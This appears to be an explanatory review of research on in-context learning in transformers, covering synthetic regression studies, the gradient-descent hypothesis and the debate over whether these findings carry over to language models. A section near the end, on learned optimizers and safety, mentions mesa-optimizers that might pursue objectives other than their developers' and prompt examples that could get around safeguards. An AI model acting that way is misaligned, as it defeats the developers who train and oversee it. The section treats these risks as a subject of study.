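# How the match between training and test tasks affects claims about emergent in-context learning

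## What is in-context learning, and what counts as a new task?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Training adjusts these weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to text, and they stay fixed afterward. In an example from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), a model given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" continues with "dog". The words "French" and "translation" don't appear in the prompt, so the model works out the task from the two pairs of words.

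Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave in-context learning its name in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. They tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) and with as many examples as fitted in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the TriviaQA benchmark, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The examples helped, but Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch when it reads them or recognizes a task from its training. They chose their terms to cover both possibilities.

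Researchers cannot easily settle this on a large language model, because its training text is enormous and nobody built it from a list of tasks. Many use synthetic-task studies instead. They train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on generated sequences of numbers and study how it learns from context. Because they generate the training data, they know exactly what the model saw. However, the training sequences usually come from the same kind of task as the test. Whether a conclusion from such a study holds for a model trained on ordinary text depends a good deal on what "new task" means in each case.

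### Tasks, families and distributions

The numerical counterpart of the French prompt is a sequence

$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}$$

in which one hidden rule $f$ links every input to its output, $y_i = f(x_i)$, and the model has to predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$. After 2, 6, 5, 15, 4 a good answer is 12, because "multiply by three" fits both pairs. In most experiments each input is a vector (a list of numbers) and the rule is linear: multiply each entry of $x$ by the matching entry of a weight vector $w$ and add up the results, or $f(x) = w^\top x$. The weight vector belongs to the task. It has nothing to do with the weights of the network.

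A task is one such rule, for instance the linear function with one particular $w$. A task family is a set of tasks of one kind, such as all linear functions or all sinusoids. A task distribution gives the probabilities with which an experimenter draws tasks. Garg and colleagues drew each of the 20 entries of $w$ from a standard normal distribution, so weight vectors of moderate length are common and very long ones almost never occur. Two experimenters can use the same task family with very different task distributions.

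Papers use these words differently. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses "task" to mean a single weight vector, as above. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a whole class of functions, such as every multiple of sin(x). The second paper reports strong "intra-task" generalization, meaning that a model trained on some multiples of sin(x) copes with other multiples. In the vocabulary above, those are new tasks from a known family.

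*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses "in-context learning" more broadly, for any case in which earlier context improves later predictions, including following instructions, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to. The synthetic studies mostly concern the narrower case, in which the model infers a rule from input-output pairs, and from here on the term refers only to that case.

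Linear tasks are popular partly because statisticians already know good ways to solve them, so experimenters can compare a trained model with these methods. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weight vector that minimizes the squared error on the examples, without assuming anything about which weight vectors are likely. Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors. Its estimate is $\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ collects the outputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bayes predictor gives the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the task distribution. For squared error, this is the posterior mean, which averages the outputs of all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the examples.

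These methods sometimes give the same predictions. If the entries of $w$ come from a standard normal distribution and the outputs have normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$, which approaches ordinary least squares (OLS) as the noise goes to zero. Changing the task distribution changes the Bayes predictor but not OLS.

### Two training losses

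Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that OLS could count as an in-context learner, since it takes example pairs and a query and returns a prediction. Unlike OLS, which a statistician designed, a transformer gets its procedure from training, which adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the training loss. The procedure therefore depends on that loss.

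In next-token pretraining, developers minimize the error in predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text from the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(t_1,\dots,t_n)\sim\text{text}}\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Most synthetic-task studies minimize the ICL objective instead. With squared error, the form that Garg and colleagues use is

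$$L_{\text{ICL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim D_F,\; x_i\sim D_X}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M_\theta\big(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i,f(x_i),x_{i+1}\big)-f(x_{i+1})\Big)^2\right]$$

The model $M_\theta$ receives $i$ complete input-output pairs and one further input, and predicts the output for that input. The formula averages the squared error of this prediction over prompts with 0 to $k$ example pairs, then over inputs from the input distribution $D_X$ and tasks from the task distribution $D_F$.

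Both losses score predictions of the next item from the items before it, and Raventós and colleagues describe their own training as next-token prediction, but the training sequences differ. Under the ICL objective, every sequence contains examples of only one task, inputs and outputs alternate in a fixed order, and only the outputs count toward the loss. The model is therefore trained on the same skill that the test measures.

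Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) introduced the term "ICL objective" in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They contrasted it with emergent ICL, the ability that appears in language models after pretraining on natural text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had already noted the puzzle of emergent ICL in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, where they observed that a language model learns from the examples in a prompt although nobody explicitly pretrained it to do so.

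Ordinary text contains some practice material. Brown and colleagues remarked that a single passage sometimes includes repeated sub-tasks, and they thought that text prediction at a large enough scale might offer a broad "natural" distribution of tasks. But nobody specified that distribution, and according to Raventós and colleagues, the usual pretraining datasets contain very few examples in the right format for in-context learning.

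### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose a group has trained a transformer on linear regression with the ICL objective and now wants to test it on something new. The group has at least four options, and some are much harder for the model than others.

| What is new | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | 1,000 fixed weight vectors | One of the same 1,000 vectors, with fresh inputs |
| The task | Weight vectors from a standard normal distribution | A fresh weight vector from the same distribution |
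| The task distribution | Weight vectors from a standard normal distribution | Weight vectors three times as long |
| The task family | Weight vectors from a standard normal distribution | A sinusoid in place of a linear function |

Testing a model on new inputs for a task it saw in training measures ordinary test error. Raventós and colleagues train a model on a finite list of weight vectors, and part of their evaluation measures this error by using vectors from that list with new inputs and new noise.

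Models are usually tested on a fresh task from the training distribution, which this report calls matched evaluation. The weight vector is new in the sense that the model has almost certainly never seen it. This is what Garg and colleagues mean by "unseen" functions in their main experiments. Theorists mostly use the same setup. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, write $\mathbb{P}$ for the distribution of training tasks and $\mathbb{Q}$ for the distribution of test tasks, and observe that existing analyses often assume $\mathbb{P} = \mathbb{Q}$.

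Even when the training and test distributions differ, the test tasks can belong to the same family. Garg and colleagues also tested weight vectors scaled by factors from one third to 3. In 20 dimensions, a standard normal vector has a length of about 4.4, give or take 0.7. Tripling it gives a length of about 13, which the training distribution would in practice never produce, though the task is still linear. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the training and test tasks more cleanly. They placed all weight vectors on the surface of a sphere, trained on those within a chosen angle of one pole, and tested on narrow bands that reached almost to the opposite pole.

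A test task differs most from the training tasks when its function comes from another family. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, asked whether a model can predict well from examples of a function whose class was not in its training data. In one test, they trained a model on linear functions and sinusoids, but never on combinations of the two, and then gave it examples of a weighted sum of one of each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, likewise use "OOD tasks" (out-of-distribution tasks) for functions that the model did not encounter in training.

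In a paper, "unseen task" may mean a new task drawn from the training distribution, one drawn from a shifted distribution, or one from a different family of tasks. A claim that a model "solves unseen tasks" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experimenters chose those tasks.

The borders are not sharp either. Raventós and colleagues drew a finite list of weight vectors from a normal distribution, trained only on that list, and then tested on a fresh vector from the same distribution. They call such tasks fundamentally new, while Goddard and colleagues describe the same design as a test within the training distribution. Both readings are defensible because the fresh vector has probability zero under the list but is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution that produced the list.

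The choice of reading affects how surprising a success looks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) judges whether a task is new against the list, and calls generalization to a vector outside it "rather paradoxical", because the optimal solution to the training objective would treat every context as one of the listed tasks or a mixture of them.

What counts as one family also depends partly on how researchers group functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues put dense linear functions, whose weight vectors have no zero entries, and sparse ones, with only a few nonzero entries, in separate classes. Training on dense functions and testing on sparse ones therefore changes the family under their grouping, but only shifts the distribution if all linear functions count as one family.

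Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs but not the rule that maps inputs to outputs. For example, $w$ might stay the same while the inputs become three times as large. This shift can accompany any of the four tests, and a model that tolerates one change may not tolerate another. Garg and colleagues' model was more robust to rescaled weight vectors than to rescaled inputs.

### What the test tasks have to do with the training data

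In most synthetic-task studies, the experimenters choose the training and test task distributions and make them the same. A mechanism that appears under those conditions may have emerged because of the match. For a language model, how the training text relates to the test tasks is largely unknown. Shen and colleagues call this relation "complicated" and add that the text certainly does not consist only of sequences that spell out those tasks.

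Brown and colleagues put the possibilities on a spectrum. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations from exactly the test distribution. Further along, the model meets a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to one style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill entirely from the prompt. They expected different tasks to fall at different points on the spectrum. GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, whereas unscrambling words or using an invented word looked more like learning from the prompt.

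Searching the training text for test items does not settle whether a task is new, because the search finds only shared wording, and shared wording and shared tasks do not always occur together. Brown and colleagues ran such a search, and it flagged 25% of the test examples in a German–English translation benchmark. On inspection, all the matches were in one language, with no translations alongside them. The search also found 132 Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, but they appeared in the training text in a different format from the one in the test.

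Unlike a bare number sequence, a language prompt can also include an instruction that is itself new. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) distinguish instructions that pretraining did not cover from target tasks that it did not cover. They also consider long tasks that are absent from pretraining but break down into steps that are present. By their account, existing theory mainly explains ICL as identifying a task already represented in pretraining. That leaves unclear whether ICL can succeed when the task was not there. Brown and colleagues recorded much the same uncertainty about GPT-3 in 2020.

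## What did the synthetic studies find, and what did they claim about language models?

Brown and colleagues had left open whether a language model learns new tasks or recognizes old ones. Garg and colleagues asked a question they could test by experiment, which was whether a transformer can be trained to learn a chosen class of functions in context. By their definition, a model can do this if its average error stays below a set level for a given distribution of functions and a given distribution of inputs, so success is always relative to those two distributions.

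### Linear functions and three harder families

The transformer was a small version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, about 18,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It started from random parameters and was never trained on text. At each of 500,000 training steps, Garg and colleagues generated 64 new prompts, each with its own weight vector. The inputs came from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution as the weight vectors, and the outputs contained no noise. Training began with easier prompts, whose inputs varied in only 5 dimensions, and the researchers added the other dimensions one at a time. This helped a great deal on larger problems. In 50 dimensions, a model that didn't start with easier prompts had barely improved after 500,000 steps.

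Twenty noiseless examples determine a 20-dimensional weight vector exactly, so the error of ordinary least squares (OLS) falls to zero after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Its error also stayed close to that of OLS with fewer than 20 examples, when many weight vectors fit the data equally well.

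Garg and colleagues present seemingly decisive evidence that the model did not just memorize its training tasks and pick the nearest one. The model had seen 32 million weight vectors in training. The researchers calculated that even the best of these would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task, hundreds of times the error they measured when the model was given 40 examples. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, and it did about as well, although the best of those vectors would have given an error of around 0.5. These results don't show how far the learned procedure generalizes, because the new vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors.

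For three other families of functions on 20-dimensional inputs, they trained a new transformer each time and compared it with a method suited to the family:

| Family | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions with 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, a regression method that favors zero weights) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which combines many small trees) |
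| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same shape, trained on the examples) |

The transformer had an advantage over XGBoost in the decision-tree comparison, which looks like the most impressive result. It had been trained on a huge number of trees of exactly this kind, whereas XGBoost is a general-purpose method. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use, its error halved to 0.31.

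The transformer trained on neural networks also learned linear functions in context, though far more slowly than OLS. Its error fell from 0.34 after 20 examples to 0.01 after 100. Linear functions are a special case of the networks it was trained on, but random sampling would practically never produce one.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Garg and colleagues tested the transformer trained on linear functions on matched prompts, and then changed the prompts in two ways without retraining it. In some tests the whole prompt differed from the training prompts, and in others the query differed from the examples before it.

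Rescaling belongs to the first group. With 40 examples, tripling the weight vector raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third of their size gave an error of 0.30. OLS would have made no error in any of these cases. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model matched OLS for the first 10 examples and then stopped improving. The model did better when the inputs were confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, with an error of 0.0014 after 20 examples.

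They also added noise to the outputs. The model's error mostly matched that of OLS, including the jump when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Ridge regression would have done better, but the model had trained only on clean data, so nothing in its training favored ridge regression over OLS.

In one test from the second group, the example inputs all had the same pattern of positive and negative signs, and the query had a different one. The error was 0.004 after 40 examples, so the model was evidently not copying the answers of nearby examples. In another test, the query pointed in a direction that the examples contained no information about, and the model sensibly answered close to zero.

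They concluded that the model "has indeed learnt to perform linear regression to some generality". The qualifier "to some generality" seems fair, given how badly the model did on tripled inputs. They wrote that the implications for language models needed "further investigation", and that the extent to which large models learn in this way "is still open".

### Which algorithm does the model run?

A model's predictions can match those of OLS even if the model computes them differently. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the procedure the model uses. One candidate was gradient descent, which starts with a guess at the weight vector and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Another was ridge regression, computed exactly by adding one example at a time.

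They first chose a transformer's weights by hand to prove that a fixed number of layers can carry out one step of either method, and that more layers can carry out more steps. These proofs show what is enough to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on linear regression in 8 dimensions. The squared difference between a 16-layer model's predictions and those of OLS was less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples, while a single step of gradient descent matched the model's predictions much less closely. With noisy outputs, the best match was the Bayes predictor, here ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the entries of the weight vector. When they changed the training distribution, the transformer learned a different method.

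The algorithm that a model most resembled also depended on its depth. A one-layer model was closest to one step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like OLS.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate results from the transformer's activations. The probes could recover $X^\top y$, which both candidate methods need, from about layer 7 and the fitted weight vector from about layer 12. An explicit calculation would produce them in the same order. But the format differed from that of the hand-built versions, and they called this evidence preliminary.

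They also noted that their models were "directly trained on an ICL objective", a phrase they used before Shen and colleagues did, and mentioned separately that ICL emerges in models trained on general text. They concluded that "some in-context learning appears to involve familiar algorithms". They mentioned language models as something others could study with the same methods.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

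A month later came a simpler construction and a bolder hypothesis, from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The construction needs only one attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt. Each position holds a vector $e_j$, from which the layer computes a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Position $j$ then receives the values of the other positions, each weighted by how well its key matches the query $q_j$. Ordinary attention passes these weights through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left the softmax out, which gives linear attention:

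$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j)$$

Now take the regression loss on the $N$ examples in the prompt, and one gradient step on it from an initial weight matrix $W_0$ with step size $\eta$:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

The step changes the prediction for an input $x_j$ by

$$\Delta W x_j=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j).$$

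This is a sum over the examples, in which each term is a prediction error times a similarity between two inputs. Linear attention computes sums of just this shape, with the error as the value and the similarity as the match between key and query. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore stored each example as a single vector $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$ and set the layer's matrices to

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I.$$

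The key and query matrices pick out the inputs, and the value matrix computes the error $W_0x_i-y_i$. The layer therefore replaces each $y_j$ with $y_j-\Delta W x_j$. The query has no output yet, so the construction puts $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$ in its place. The layer turns this into $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, and reversing the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step, without any change to the transformer's own weights.

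For the earlier prompt 2, 6, 5, 15, 4, one step of the construction from $W_0=0$ gives a slope of $\frac{\eta}{2}(2\cdot 6+5\cdot 15)=43.5\,\eta$. With $\eta=2/29$, the slope is exactly 3 and the prediction for 4 is 12. But the step size is built into the layer, so if all the numbers in the prompt are three times as large, the layer produces a slope of 27 instead of the correct 3.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten examples each, drawing a new weight vector for every task, and compared the layer with the hand-built construction. The two made almost the same predictions. Their matrices also nearly matched after a correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights performed just as well. When the researchers enlarged the inputs, the trained layer and gradient descent failed in the same way.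 Together, these results are much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone.

The match with gradient descent became looser as the models became more like real transformers. Deeper linear models did better than plain gradient descent. A variant that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well, but it needed ten extra tuned parameters for a five-layer model, and averaging the weights no longer worked. The agreement was worse with softmax attention and the usual normalization layers. When inputs and outputs were in separate positions, as in most other studies, a two-layer model performed only one gradient step, apparently because it used the first layer to join each input to its output.

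Later papers reached different conclusions about which algorithm transformers learn. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn and colleagues stressed that a transformer needs particular weights to run an algorithm, and that it was unclear whether training would find them. They proved that the optimal weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix adjusts the step's direction. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu and colleagues argued that trained transformers instead use a second-order method, which accounts for the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

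In their introduction, Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that in-context learning in language models may "emerge through mechanisms similar to the ones we discuss here". They also expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process", but their title has no such qualification.

### From regression to GPT

The boldest claim came from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, who studied pretrained language models. They also removed the softmax, and then split the output of an attention layer into a part that comes from the query text and a part that comes from the examples:

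$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)\,q$$

Here $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the layer would apply with no examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning), and each $x'_i$ is the internal vector of one token in the examples. The sum has the same form as the change a gradient step makes to a weight matrix, so Dai and colleagues called the vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" and described ICL as implicit finetuning, meaning extra training on the examples.

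This derivation proves less than von Oswald's. In his construction the values are prediction errors, so the sum is the gradient of a known loss. Here the values are whatever the pretrained model computes, and the derivation doesn't specify a loss whose gradient would equal the sum. The case for calling this gradient descent therefore depends on the experiments.

Those experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. Dai and colleagues compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with finetuning the models on the same examples. To make finetuning more like ICL, they trained for a single pass and adjusted only the key and value matrices. Of the answers that finetuning corrected, ICL also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average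 cosine similarity of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with roughly zero for random changes.

On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly with examples in the prompt and 73.9% after finetuning. The overlap on that dataset was 91.8%. A method that gets nearly everything right will also get right most of what a weaker method does, whether or not the two work the same way, although the overlap counts only questions that the model had missed without examples. The cosine similarities are clearly above chance but far from 1, the value for identical directions.

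Dai and colleagues called themselves "the first ones to explain in-context learning in real scenarios", as opposed to "toy" tasks such as linear regression, and wrote that their results "prove" that in-context learning behaves like finetuning. But they conceded in their limitations section that ordinary attention, which uses softmax, may work in a more complex way. Shen and colleagues later tested the claim more strictly on a language model.

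### The gradient-descent account in 2025 and 2026

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that needs no linear attention. In a transformer, a small feed-forward network follows each attention layer. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that network, $a$ the attention output without the examples, and $\delta$ the change that the examples make to it. Deleting the examples from the prompt and adding

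$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

to $W$ leaves the block's output exactly as it was, because $(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$. The examples thus have the same effect as a small change to the weights, though a different change for each query.

This holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it cannot on its own show that a model is learning. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as gradient steps, but acknowledge that this form is "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". Any series of additions can be written that way. The steps exactly match gradient descent on the regression loss only for linear attention with weights that they chose for the purpose, much as in von Oswald's construction. They also report that the implicit changes resemble real finetuning in ordinary transformers, but those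 transformers were trained on linear functions. The same algebraic point applies to Dai's derivation, since a sum in the form of a weight update need not be the gradient of anything useful.

Researchers still take seriously the idea that in-context learning works by gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by a form of gradient descent, and *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (2025) argues for the claim in its title. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent among the main theories of in-context learning, alongside averaging over the hypotheses that fit the prompt.

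### Learned optimizers and safety

Von Oswald and colleagues said that their trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. This inner process has its own objective, separate from the training objective. In the attention layer described above, the inner objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt.

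That objective is harmless, but Hubinger and colleagues worried more generally that an optimizer might arise inside a model when nobody wants one, and that it might pursue something other than what the developers trained for. Developers choose the training loss, but they don't directly choose the objective of such an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative". A small transformer that runs gradient descent on its prompt therefore looked like a first concrete example of such an optimizer, though not of the danger they described.

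The training in the earlier experiments, however, had required models to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, acknowledged that this training regime had "forced" ICL. They instead trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, with no division into inputs and outputs. In the simplest version, each item was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. They again found structures that matched gradient-based algorithms. When they gave these models ordinary regression prompts, the predictions improved with more examples, but were less accurate than they could have been because the models also treated each output as if it predicted the next input.

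This is closer to language modeling, but perhaps not by as much as it sounds. Each sequence still followed one hidden rule, and von Oswald and colleagues drew a new rule for each one, so a model could predict well only by inferring the rule from context. They limited their explanation to "the settings we have considered" and wrote that more work was needed on other settings.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, made the same distinction between controlled experiments and language models. They accepted that transformers can optimize internally in controlled experiments, and called the evidence for simple supervised tasks "overwhelming". For models trained on the language modeling objective, they wrote, "it is not yet clear whether and when" this happens. They also described a rival view, that ICL is a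 collection of pattern-matching rules closely tied to the training distribution, and noted that researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use even for linear regression.

Which of these theories is right matters for safety. Examples in a prompt can change what a model does after its developers have finished testing it, and Anwar and colleagues warn that such examples could unlock dangerous abilities or get around safeguards. A model that can optimize for whatever its prompt specifies would presumably be harder to predict than one that only recombines patterns from training. To find out which kind a language model is, Anwar and colleagues recommend studying training tasks that better reflect the structure of language.

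## Why does training on the test's own task family weaken the conclusion?

Small transformers can match ordinary least squares (OLS) on regression prompts. Shen and colleagues argued at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning that this does not show that language models also learn in context by running a standard algorithm, because what a transformer could do with suitable weights is a separate question from what the language models people actually use do.

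### Two hypotheses about gradient descent

Their hypothesis 1 is that in-context learning (ICL) is equivalent to gradient descent for any transformer that comes out of ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. They define "equivalent" strictly. Take a model $M$ with weights $\Theta_0$ and put the examples $S_1,\dots,S_N$ and a query $x$ in its prompt. Then, separately, run gradient descent on the same examples to get new weights $\Theta_S$, and give the updated model the query alone. The two procedures are equivalent if the outputs agree for every choice of examples and query:

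$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1,\dots,S_N,x)=M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

Gradient descent may update the whole model or only a smaller model that the transformer represents internally, like the regression model in von Oswald's construction.

Hypothesis 2 is that, for a given task, there exist some transformer weights with which ICL is equivalent to gradient descent. The two hypotheses differ in their quantifiers:

$$\text{Hypothesis 1:}\quad \text{for all } \Theta \text{ from natural pretraining and all tasks } f,\ \text{ICL}\equiv\text{GD}$$

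$$\text{Hypothesis 2:}\quad \text{for a given task } f,\ \text{there exists } \Theta \text{ such that } \text{ICL}\equiv\text{GD}$$

Showing that a transformer can do something with the right weights is not evidence that language models do it, because different weights can make a transformer do many things. For example, some weights make a transformer ignore every example in its prompt, but their existence is not evidence that language models ignore their prompts.

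The hand-built weights of Akyürek and von Oswald support hypothesis 2 directly. Their trained models support the slightly stronger claim that training can find such weights if the training data consist of regression problems. Shen and colleagues treat both as evidence for hypothesis 2, which seems to understate the experimental results a little. But this doesn't affect their main point, since neither kind of evidence involves a model that learned from text.

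A single pretrained model and a single task would be enough to refute hypothesis 1. Shen and colleagues concede that it "may be too strong" and that a more reasonable version might restrict the tasks or the number of examples, but they kept the general version because nobody has worked out what the restrictions should be. They attribute a claim like hypothesis 1 to Dai and colleagues, and they read Akyürek and von Oswald as arguing for hypothesis 2. The objection applies equally if hypothesis 1 is weakened from "any pretrained model" to "most pretrained models", because a proof that suitable weights exist does not show whether pretraining on text leads to them.

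### What the ICL objective changes

According to Shen and colleagues, training on the ICL objective changes two things at once. The first is the set of tasks, since the model is trained on the same restricted distribution that researchers later use to test it. A language model gets no such training for most of the tasks people give it.

The second is the set of models that training can produce. A regression model can rely on the fixed layout of its training sequences, because it never sees anything else. A language model has to work out that the prompt contains examples, where each one ends and which part is the answer. Shen and colleagues say that the relationship between the two sets of models is unclear and that the earlier papers don't discuss it. They call it misleading to use "Transformers" for both sets and "ICL" for both abilities. The complaint is fair, at least about titles, since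 *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* doesn't mention linear regression.

Regression prompts and language-model prompts also provide different information. Twenty noiseless examples of a 20-dimensional linear function contain everything needed to answer the query. In the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the two pairs only indicate that the task is translation, and the model must already know that "chien" means "dog". Without the pairs, "chien" could begin a French sentence or a dictionary entry, so much of the difficulty lies in choosing among plausible tasks. A regression model that has seen only linear functions never has to make this choice. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest that a language model may recognize the task from the examples and then use what it already knows. The difference is one of degree, because prompts with arbitrary labels or invented words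 are closer to regression.

Shen and colleagues also doubt that ordinary pretraining would produce the hand-built weights. Von Oswald's construction multiplies by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so the weights would have to change with the length of the prompt, and with no examples the factor is infinite. This wasn't a problem in von Oswald's main experiments, where each task had ten examples. The construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and the real matrices are much less sparse. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating the model's internal coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

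Shen and colleagues' better point is that in GPT-J, another language model, the ability to classify news articles in context stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing. Many weight settings can therefore produce emergent ICL, so a proof about one setting covers very little of it. Shen and colleagues also found that ICL and actual gradient descent behave differently in LLaMA, but the argument so far doesn't rely on that result.

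### The loss already predicts the match with regression

Standard results about regression also give a statistical reason, unrelated to transformers, to expect the match with OLS or ridge regression, as *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) explains.

Let $C$ be the whole prompt, meaning the examples and the query input, and let $m(C)$ be the model's prediction. Many tasks could have produced the same prompt, so the correct output $y$ remains uncertain. For a fixed prompt, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

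$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m(C))^2\mid C\big]=\operatorname{Var}(y\mid C)+\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid C]-m(C)\big)^2$$

The model can't affect the first part. The second part is zero only when $m(C)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid C]$, the posterior mean of the output. The training loss averages this error over all prompts, so a model flexible enough to give each prompt its own answer minimizes the loss by predicting $\mathbb{E}[y\mid C]$ for every prompt. That prediction rule is the Bayes predictor for the training task distribution.

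The derivation applies to any flexible model because it doesn't rely on attention, layers or gradient descent on the prompt. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz note that an equivalent result holds for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

With normal weights and normal noise, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose the entries of the weight vector $w$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $w$ given the examples is proportional to

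$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

$$\frac{X^\top(y-Xw)}{\sigma^2}=\frac{w}{\tau^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w=\Big(X^\top X+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

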